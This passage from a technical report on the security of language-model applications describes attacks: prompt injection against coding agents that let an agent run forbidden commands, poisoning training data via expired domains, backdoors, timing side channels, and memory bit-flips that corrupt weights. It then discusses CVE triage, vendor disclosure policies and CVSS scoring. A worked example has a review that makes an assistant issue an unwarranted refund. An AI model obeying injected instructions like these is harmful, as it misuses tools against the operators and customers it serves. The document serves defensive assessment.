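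Dividing the attack into steps supports Mahammadli's position on running code. If the environment contains nothing valuable and has no route out, an attacker gains little by misleading the model. But isolation doesn't protect the agent's report. Hidden text could still lead the agent to describe a dangerous library as safe, and someone might then install it. The AI Now Institute's warning therefore still applies when people rely on the agent's judgement. The experiment was a proof of concept, so it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

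In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented further attacks on coding agents at the Black Hat security conference. He tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with default settings in the vendors' own public projects. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the common weakness was in the software around the models, which manages their tools, permissions and memory. One component marked something as safe, and another later relied on that label for a more dangerous purpose.

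Google's flaws show why separate steps matter. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces a Google advisory that covers two of them under a single severity score of 10 out of 10. In automated runs, Gemini CLI loaded settings from its working folder, even if a stranger had supplied the folder, and malicious settings could run commands regardless of what the model did. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee as saying that this happened before the agent's isolated environment had started.

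The other flaw was in a mode that runs commands without asking for approval. Operators could list the commands they wanted to allow, but in this mode the agent ignored the details of the list. An injected instruction could therefore make the model propose a forbidden command, and the agent would run it. Testing with a stub that proposed forbidden commands would have exposed the flaw at once, but a harmless stub would have missed it.

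| Agent | Flaw in the software | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | It loaded settings from untrusted folders | The operator must first mark the folder as trusted | An operator may trust the wrong folder |
| Gemini CLI | It ignored the list of allowed commands | It now obeys the list | Injected text can still misuse an allowed command |
| Codex | A later stage trusted a file that an attacker could change in an earlier one | OpenAI separated the stages in its own project | Injected text can still mislead a stage, and other companies may have the old arrangement |
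| Claude Code | It could fetch anything from one approved website without asking | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 | Injected text can still reach the model |

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the Claude Code flaw as the last of three that Meged found. Each time Anthropic blocked one route, he found another. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of the last flaw, gives it a medium severity score of 6 out of 10 and notes that a reliable attack required getting untrusted text into the model's input. All three patches may have been correct, but they left the model as easy to mislead as before, so an attacker could immediately use each new flaw in the software.

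Official advisories confirm the Google and Anthropic flaws, but the details of the Codex flaw come from press reports of Meged's talk. Other agents have similar problems. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the agents in one survey checked commands with filters that interpreted the commands differently from the program that ran them.

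### Buying expired web domains to change training data

Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains on one downloads the pages or pictures from the original sites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini, Will Pearce and others, 2023) drew attention to a weakness in this arrangement. The domains that host the material sometimes expire and go up for sale, and a buyer can control part of the dataset by putting new content at the old addresses (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

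This attack also has three steps. The attacker first buys the domain, which exploits no bug. A developer's download program then accepts the new content because it comes from the listed address. Finally, training on that content changes θ.

A patch can block the download. The publisher of the list records a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, and the download program rejects any item that no longer matches. The program would also reject items with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake or a resized picture. The fingerprints protect only against changes made after the publisher recorded them. If the attacker already owned the domain by then, the fingerprint will match the poisoned version. A developer who crawls the web afresh has no earlier fingerprint to compare.

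The patch does not fix models already trained on the poisoned content. Two developers who used the same list in different months may also have trained on different data, so one can't check the other's model by inspecting their own copy.

Since 2023, it has become clearer that an attacker doesn't need to own a website. Graf and colleagues found that a comment on somebody else's page can also reach training data. In asset-centric terms, someone who buys a domain can change its pages arbitrarily, while a commenter can only add to other people's pages, but both end up influencing the model's parameters, θ.

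The shared label covers very different amounts of effort. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A domain with 250 listed pages could supply all of them if they passed the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages, so a commenter who chose pages at random would have to try about 7,350 to find 250 with comments. The filters would then remove most of what the commenter posted. An assessor should therefore record how much of an asset the attacker controls as well as the kind of control.

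Attackers can also exploit unclaimed names in software. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who registered several unclaimed package names and published packages under them that reported back when run. Coding agents installed the packages, and within an hour the researchers received a report from a machine at one of the 500 largest US companies. A few dozen more reports followed. An attacker's package can do harm as soon as it runs, while poisoned web content has to survive filtering and training first. Companies can prevent such installations with an ordinary rule that agents may install only approved packages.

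### Inferring conversations from traffic and timing

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its length or timing. This matters for chat assistants because many send a reply one token at a time, so that the user can start reading before the model has finished.

Suppose the server sends each token in its own encrypted message, which is 60 bytes longer than the token. The reply "Your refund is approved" then produces messages of 64, 67, 63 and 69 bytes, if each word is one token and includes the space before it. "Your refund was refused" produces 64, 67, 64 and 68. Someone watching the network, such as the operator of a café's wireless connection, could tell the two replies apart without breaking the encryption.

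Real conversations are harder because the eavesdropper doesn't have a list of two possible replies. They would have to learn what patterns typical replies produce and then guess, so they would probably recognise a subject more often than the exact words. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would call this inspecting the output indirectly. If the eavesdropper reconstructs some of the text, they can partially inspect the output.

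This attack exploits a flaw in how the server sends text, not a mistake by the model. A person typing different replies through the same interface would leak information in the same way, though a stub that always gave the same reply would have nothing to reveal. The eavesdropper guesses on their own computer, where nobody can patch the guessing, so the repair has to remove the pattern that makes the guesses possible. A patch can make every message the same length or send many tokens together, although the number of messages may still reveal roughly how long the reply was.

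The shop's output filter gives it some accidental protection. If the filter checks the whole reply before the customer sees any of it, the server can send the reply in one piece and reveal only its total length and the delay. An engineer who later made replies appear word by word, so that the assistant felt faster, would introduce the leak without changing the model or the encryption.

Another leak comes from caching. An inference server can save its intermediate calculations for the beginning of one input and reuse them for later inputs that begin with the same text. This saves the shop computation because every x starts with the same system prompt. But if a shared cache also stores customers' messages, one customer can send a guess at another's message and measure how quickly the reply starts. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

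If the server processes 5,000 input tokens a second, reusing 1,000 tokens saves 0.2 seconds, which is easy to notice. Reusing 20 tokens saves only 0.004 seconds, which ordinary variation in internet delays could hide. The attacker can't simply repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts their own guess into the cache. The attack is therefore better suited to confirming that someone sent a long, known document than to reading a short, unknown message.

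Here the attacker doesn't have to read the model's answers. The shop can patch the flaw by sharing only the results computed for the system prompt between customers and keeping everything else separate, though the server will then repeat a little more work. Customers may still notice that replies are slower when many people are using the assistant, so they can monitor its use but can't learn what anyone wrote.

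### Hardware faults that change the weights

A model's weights can be corrupted in memory even when the copy on disk is correct. Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical charge. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads certain locations can disturb the charge in neighbouring locations and flip a bit there, even though it has no permission to write to them. This fault is called Rowhammer. An attacker who rents space on the same physical machine as a model might be able to use it to change the model's weights.

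The effect depends on which bit flips. In one common two-byte format, a number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets its size, and ten for its remaining digits. Take a weight of 0.5:

- Flipping the lowest digit bit changes it from 0.5 to about 0.5005.
- Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹⁶, which gives 0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768.

A model with 8 billion parameters in this format has 128 billion bits. Most random flips would probably make no visible difference, but one in a bad place could ruin every answer. Making the model misbehave in a particular way without anyone noticing is much harder, because the attacker has to know which bits to flip and then manage to flip them. The shop's use of an open-weight model makes those bits easier to identify, because the fine-tuned weights are probably close to the published ones.

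Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe such a fault as a transient write to the weights during inference, which may let an attacker change the model's decisions. For the mechanism test, the assessor has to consider the hardware as well as the code, because the memory failed to keep what the program had stored, even though every program ran as specified and the model learned nothing new.

An ordinary code patch can't repair a faulty memory chip. Error-correcting memory can repair many single flipped bits, and renting a whole machine keeps other customers' programs off it. The server can also regularly compare the weights in memory with a known fingerprint. Checking only the file on disk would miss the change, since that file is still correct.

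Reloading the file removes the fault from the running model without retraining, so this damage to θ is far easier to repair than poisoning, as long as somebody notices it. Reloading doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime, such as ordering refunds, and the attacker can try again if the hardware is still vulnerable.

### A review that triggers a refund

Suppose a man buys a kettle from the shop and posts a review containing an instruction to refund his order. Later, another customer asks the assistant whether the kettle leaks. The assistant fetches the reviews, follows the instruction and calls the refund tool, which sends the man his money.

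| Step | What the man gains | Would a harmless stub prevent it? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website stores his review | Full control over one text | No | None needed, since the shop wants reviews |
| The shop's program adds the review to x | Contributes to x | No, the program can add it whatever the model does | Keep reviews out of runs that can issue refunds |
| The model outputs a refund call for his order | Influences y | Yes | Training, which makes it rarer |
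| The refund tool pays | A refund he isn't entitled to | Yes, though a hostile stub would still get the money | Check whose order it is |

The model wrongly treated a sentence in a review as a reason to move money, and the tool checked only that the request came from the assistant, which is allowed to refund any order. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They are right about the payment, because the tool should have checked who was entitled to the refund.

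The shop can patch the tool so that it refunds only orders that belong to the logged-in customer. The tool must get her identity from the login system. If it relied on a customer number in the model's output, an instruction in the review could make the model supply the man's number, and the refund would pass the check.

The patch helps far more than a moderately better model would. At the earlier success rate of 4.5%, the man has a 99% chance of getting his refund within 100 conversations, assuming the conversations are independent. A model that followed the instructions in his review half as often would lower this only to about 90%. With the ownership check in place, he gets nothing from other customers' conversations, even if the model follows them every time.

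The review could still make the assistant refund the other customer's own kettle when she hadn't asked for a refund. The man would gain nothing, but somebody who disliked the shop might do this to cost the shop money. The shop can prevent this by having her confirm the refund with a button that the model can't press.

Narisetty and colleagues connect such measures with a rule from the Biba model, an older scheme for protecting data from improper changes. Once a process has read untrusted data, it may no longer authorise important actions. In the shop, the assistant loses that authority when it reads a review, and the customer authorises the order by pressing the button. The rule depends on data being correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted. If the customer pastes a stranger's text into her message, the shop's code will treat it as her own words. The button should therefore show the order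 and the amount so she can see what she is approving.

The shop can test the ownership check by using a stub in place of the model that always requests a refund for the wrong customer. The tool should refuse every request. Once the real model is in use, the tool should log any requests it refuses. An honest conversation should rarely lead to a refund request for somebody else's order, so even one is a good reason to read the reviews the assistant had just fetched.

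## Sorting vulnerability reports and deciding who fixes them

The shop would probably first hear about the kettle review when a customer emailed about a refund she hadn't asked for. Whoever opens the email has to decide whether it describes a security flaw, which of the causes can be fixed, and who can fix them. Software companies have made these decisions for decades using shared rules and catalogues. The maintainers have spent more than three years working out how those rules and catalogues apply to language models.

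### The CVE definition of a vulnerability

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and a product's CNA is often the company that makes it. CNAs follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

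These rules define a vulnerability in two parts. One is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy, which is the broad definition Spring and colleagues use.

Nothing in it excludes language models, and a CNA may not turn down a report solely because the product uses AI. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for the problem while they argue about it. Some of the more detailed rules also affect the attacks described so far:

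- Getting past a detection method that is imperfect by nature does not normally count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific flaw. Most jailbreaks that evade a filter would fail this test. The programming error in Anthropic's filter would probably pass it.
- A CNA may assign an identifier to a product that somebody has turned malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, but it doesn't have to.
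- A default setting that directly enables an attack should count. An inference server that accepts strangers' commands as soon as someone installs it would be an example.
- Changes in the world can turn an accepted method into a vulnerability. The CVE Program's examples include cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure, and one of the identifiers it cites, CVE-2004-2761, belongs to MD5.

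The rule on shared technology is harder to apply to prompt injection. Under that rule, when many products are vulnerable because they use the same functionality, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use it, and otherwise they all share one. David C's view that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection supports a single identifier, while designs such as CaMeL, which enforce limits outside the model, support separate ones. In practice CNAs have given applications separate identifiers, which makes sense if their makers could have built them more safely.

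### From the first discussion to a draft playbook

The CVE Board (2023), which oversees the program, discussed AI in July 2023. Members wanted a public statement on what counts as a vulnerability in AI, and their notes give "a model training issue" as one example of what doesn't. They decided that the subject needed more time than the next revision of the rules allowed.

In August 2023, the CVE Board invited speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft. They divided an AI product into the application, the framework that runs the model, and the model itself. According to the meeting notes, developers can stop most attacks in the application. Someone also pointed out that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) might not realise they could already assign identifiers to AI flaws. CVE-2019-20634, for example, covers the cloning of a machine learning model.

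A working group on AI followed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's article *No CVE, No Problem*. By early January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the Board to review and had asked its members in which specific cases they would assign an identifier. Later that month it told the Board that the results were "surprisingly mixed", even though the respondents had chosen to work on this question.

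On 1 October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Board's minutes (2025) mention two main subjects, flaws in loading model files and prompt injection. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted a sharper distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and they hadn't decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

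The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. The rules of August 2026 name six companion documents, none specifically about AI, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The public forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July was about the growing number of ordinary vulnerabilities that people find with AI tools. A CNA that receives a report of prompt injection today probably has to rely on the general definition, earlier cases and its own judgement.

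### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a position close to the working group's. Model weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, so NVIDIA looks for the exploitable flaw in the program. NVIDIA argues that most proposals to assign a CVE to a model concern a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical tendency that models generally have, such as memorising data.

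To decide whether a model itself should get an identifier, NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of inference in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it?

Suppose the assistant repeats a customer's address from an old ticket. NVIDIA would answer no to the first question, because the model was predicting likely text as designed, and no to the second, because other models can leak their training data in the same way. NVIDIA compares such cases to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a carelessly written application to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application.

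The comparison draws attention to code that somebody can change quickly. But it is hard to see when anyone could answer yes to the first question. Every output, however harmful, is what the model f computes from its input x and parameters θ, so a model only "fails at inference" if the code or hardware breaks. MD5 has a CVE even though it, too, computes what it was defined to compute.

The second question is more useful, although the answer may be yes more often than NVIDIA expects. One of the attacks in Luo and colleagues' food experiment usually worked on one model and rarely on another. A company choosing between the two models would want to know that, and changing models would be a remedy for that attack. But a success rate is awkward to record in a vulnerability database, because rewording the attack can quickly change the rate.

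NVIDIA accepts one possible exception: a particular set of weights that contains a backdoor because somebody deliberately poisoned the training data. People can name, search for and delete that specific file. Even here, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where data and files came from. Limiting the exception to deliberate poisoning is a weakness, because a person who discovers a trigger usually can't tell how it got there, and everyone running the file needs a warning either way.

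### The case for tracking flaws in models

Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers slows down repairs. If researchers each describe the same data-poisoning method differently, defenders have more trouble writing detection rules, working out mitigations and setting deadlines. This is plausible, but a shared name helps most when the people reading it can act on it.

Other proposals aim to get reports to the right person. Piao and colleagues describe calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. Some of these proposals cover bias and misuse as well as security. A relay would help the shop, because a jailbreak that a customer finds in its assistant may work on every other product built on the same open weights, and the customer probably doesn't know which model the shop uses. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that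 application makers forward such reports to the model's developer or publish which AI services they depend on and where to report flaws in them.

The case for CVE identifiers seems strongest for backdoors in open-weight models. When a company repairs a model on its own servers, all its customers start using the repaired version. But a shop that runs its own copy of the weights remains exposed until it learns of the backdoor and replaces the file. The CVE rules recommend an identifier when people other than the supplier have to act, as the shop does here. The case is weaker for a jailbreak that works on every available replacement model, because the shop could do little except adjust its filter.

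### CWE-1427 and the records that cite it

A CVE identifies one flaw in one or more products. MITRE's related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), identifies the type of mistake behind it. In November 2024, MITRE added an entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. MITRE files this under command injection, which places the mistake in the product that builds the prompt.

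The entry's advice varies in quality. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, which is right for its first example, where the application expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else. The shop can't restrict reviews that way because it wants whole sentences from strangers. In a second example, MITRE tells the model not to reveal a secret and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". It then suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt, which is much safer.

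MITRE also warns that jailbreaks, and injections through third-party material, may have a different root cause and need a different entry. The kettle review is an injection through third-party material, so the person reporting it might do better to cite the refund tool's missing permission check.

*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collects CVE records that cite the entry. In one case, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an item in a project's task list) from GitLab, and the solution was to upgrade. In another, the coding tool Windsurf added file names to the user's prompt, so a file name could contain instructions for the model. In both records, the affected product is an application with a version number.

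A fuller list from CIRCL contains 29 records, which is very few. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of them concerned AI, divided as follows:

- Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain: 0.0105 × 128,000 ≈ 1,340 records
- Attacks on the AI itself: 0.0052 × 128,000 ≈ 670 records

Two out of three AI-related records therefore describe ordinary software flaws, which matches the working group's impression. But the figures don't measure how common attacks on models are, because flaws often go unrecorded when a vendor declines to treat them as vulnerabilities. Automated sorting of short descriptions will also have produced some errors, and Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories in future work.

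### Where vendors accept reports

OpenAI is a CNA. Its CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise its systems, data or the software it distributes. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with what a model says, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels".

Even a technical flaw may not get a CVE identifier. OpenAI generally assigns one to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must fix themselves, but not to flaws on its own servers. This is reasonable, since nobody else can repair those servers, but it means the number of CVEs for a hosted service doesn't reliably indicate how many flaws the service has had.

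Piao and colleagues compared how large vendors handled AI reports up to August 2025. OpenAI accepted reports about model behaviour through a separate route that paid no rewards. Anthropic invited reports on model safety and had extended its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, to its safeguards. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks. It did not accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, reasoning that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Microsoft published a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Between 2018 and 2025, 46 vendors made 205 AI-related changes to their policies, so anyone reporting a flaw will need the current version.

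Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories compiled by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. For 96 vendors, or 36%, they found no public way to report a flaw. That share was 8% among companies that provide models and 68% among data science and machine learning platforms. The remaining 168 vendors had a policy or at least a contact address, but only 48 of the 264, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws.

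Among the policies that did, acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is ten of the fourteen policies that mention it, and less than 4% of all the vendors in the study. The three that accept jailbreaks are about 1%. But vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

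In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven cited expected model behaviour. Five said that nobody could reproduce such problems reliably, and two said that there was no direct way to patch them. Only the first reason concerns harm, while the others come from the difficulty of handling a learned system with a process designed for code.

Only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about discrimination, toxic output or misinformation, but these problems made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the vendors. The 41% may be too high, because journalists supply many of the incidents in that database and are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

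### Scoring severity

A vendor that accepts a report then has to decide how urgent it is. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw whose damage stays within one component is the sum of two numbers:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

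C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The four factors in the second line also take values from fixed lists, with higher values for easier attacks.

GitLab rated the impact of its prompt injection flaw as high for confidentiality and integrity and none for availability. It judged that the attack works over the network but is complex and requires an account and some action by the victim.

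- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1) ≈ 5.18
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.18
- Score: 5.18 + 1.18 = 6.36, which CVSS rounds up to 6.4

The same method gives odd results for a jailbreak. If a customer gets the shop's assistant to write a page of abuse that nobody else reads, an assessor may enter 0 for C, I and A. That makes the impact 0, so CVSS sets the whole score to 0 however easy the attack was. An assessor who regards the abuse as a slight loss of integrity gets an impact of 1.41 and an exploitability of 2.84, which CVSS adds and rounds up to 4.3. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the assessor considers a jailbreak a security failure.

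In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested CVSS and three other scoring systems on 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types. Three language models rated every attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning. The ratings for most factors varied little from attack to attack, so the scores did little to separate dangerous attacks from minor ones. Systems with more general factors separated them better than CVSS did.

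The result may come partly from the method, because averaging three ratings tends to reduce differences. The researchers checked their raters against nine known software vulnerabilities, and the CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly for seven. But those vulnerabilities were years old, and the models may have seen the official ratings in training.

A more basic difficulty is that the attacks came from research papers, and an attack on a model has no fixed severity until someone builds a product with that model. MITRE's entry makes the same point about prompt injection, which may produce a racial slur in one application and run an attacker's code in another. A severity score is therefore more informative for prompt injection in the shop's refund assistant than for prompt injection in general.

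### Eight reports about the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop receives eight reports in one month. Before sorting them, it needs to know the exact input used in each, which versions of the model and software were running, how many times the person tried and how many attempts succeeded. These facts matter more now that AI tools help people write reports. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and details that a model had invented. Speakers recommended short reports with a working demonstration.

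In the table, "assistant team" means the engineers who fine-tuned the model and built its tools, and "security team" means the team that already protected the website.

| Report | Class | Owner | Remedy | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer got the assistant to write racist abuse | Jailbreak | Assistant team, with a copy to the model's developer | Better filter and more refusal training, both only mitigations | Repeat the request and reworded versions many times, and check that harmless requests still work |
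| A review caused a refund to the man who wrote it | Prompt injection, then a missing check in the refund tool | Assistant team | Check whose order it is, and have the customer confirm | Use a stub that requests refunds for the wrong orders |
| The assistant repeated a customer's address from an old ticket | Extraction of training data | Assistant team, which also tells the shop's privacy officer | Remove personal details from the tickets and fine-tune again from the original weights | Try to extract other customers' details from the new model |
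| An odd phrase makes the assistant offer a refund every time | Backdoor | Assistant team if only the fine-tuned model reacts, otherwise the model's developer too | Remove the suspicious tickets and fine-tune again, or replace the original model | Try the phrase and close variants on both models |
| The model file runs commands when it loads | Software exploit | Security team | Isolate the server, replace its passwords and keys, and use a safetensors file from a trusted source | Check the format and fingerprint of every model file |
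| Strangers can open the inference server's management page | Software configuration | Security team | Require a login and block outside connections | Try to connect from outside |
| Reply times reveal whether another customer sent the same text | Software timing leak | Maintainers of the inference server, with the security team following up | Stop sharing cached messages between customers | Compare reply times from two test accounts |
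| The assistant promised a three-year guarantee that doesn't exist | Wrong answer without an attacker | Customer service manager | Fetch guarantees from the product database | Ask about a sample of products several times |

The commands in the model file are the most urgent, because they may already have given somebody the shop's passwords. The open management page comes next. The racist page can wait a few days if nobody has published it, though it would probably cause the most discussion in the office.

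Testing the original open-weight model with the same phrase helps show who should fix the backdoor. If the original model also reacts, the fault was there before the shop fine-tuned it, and other companies need to know. If only the fine-tuned model reacts, the tickets are the more likely source, although fine-tuning can also activate a behaviour that was already hidden in the original.

Few of the eight would get a CVE. The timing leak would be a good candidate if it is in the inference server's code, because everyone who runs that server has to install the fix. The management page would be another if the server's default settings leave it open. A backdoor in the original weights falls under NVIDIA's exception. The refund tool's missing check is a vulnerability by the CVE definition, but the shop wrote the tool for itself, and CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were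 never publicly available. The shop therefore needs its own numbered list to keep track of this flaw, which is its most expensive.

Retesting also differs between code and models. If the new ownership check rejects one refund for somebody else's order, it will normally reject the next one too, so a small set of tests covering each case is enough. A jailbreak that worked once in 20 attempts would fail in a single retest 95% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. MITRE therefore advises testers to run the same test several times and to repeat the tests whenever the model or its weights change.

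If an attack works on 1% of independent attempts, the team needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05). If it works on 0.1% of attempts, the team needs almost 3,000. These figures apply to one fixed wording, so the team should spend some of its attempts on new wordings.

### Two reports in the wrong hands

An employee who reads "prompt injection" in the report about the review could easily forward it to the model's developer. The developer may reply that planted instructions are a known limitation, or may add the example to its training data, which would make the attack rarer in a later version. Meanwhile, the shop has marked the report as waiting for a supplier, and the refund tool still pays out on any order, so anyone who copies the review can also get a refund. Nobody sent the report to the assistant team, which could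 have added the ownership check in an afternoon.

The opposite mistake is to treat the leaked address as an ordinary data leak. A web engineer deletes the old ticket from the archive, adds the address to the output filter's blocklist, and asks the assistant the original question again. The address no longer appears, so the engineer closes the report and the shop tells the customer that it has removed her details.

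That isn't true, because the address is still in θ, and the other customers in the archive have no protection. The engineer's retest was bound to succeed because it checked only the sentence that the filter had just been changed to block. The shop has also given a customer false information about her personal data, which may damage its reputation more than the leak.

### The shop's scope statement

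Sorting is quicker when the shop has decided in advance who owns each part. It can do this in the scope statement of its next security assessment. Outsiders will have to repair some of the parts, but a volunteer who maintains free software owes the shop nothing, so each of those parts also needs somebody inside the shop who watches for updates and installs them. The statement could read:

> The assistant team will test the fine-tuned model, the system prompt, the output filter, the review and refund tools and the code that connects them. It will look for jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of customer details and behaviour planted through the support tickets, and repeat the tests after every change to the model. The assessment excludes the remaining items in this list, which other people handle. The security team is responsible for the website, the login system, installed packages, the cloud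 account, the inference server's settings and the loading of model files, and last checked all of them on 14 September. The inference server's maintainers fix its code, and the security team installs their updates within a week. The model's developer is responsible for the original weights and the pre-training data. The head of the assistant team follows the developer's announcements and can take the assistant offline. The cloud provider is responsible for the hardware, with the security team as its contact, and the payment company for its own systems, with the finance manager as its contact. The customer service manager handles wrong answers that involve no attacker. The head of security is responsible for anything not listed here until she assigns it to someone else.
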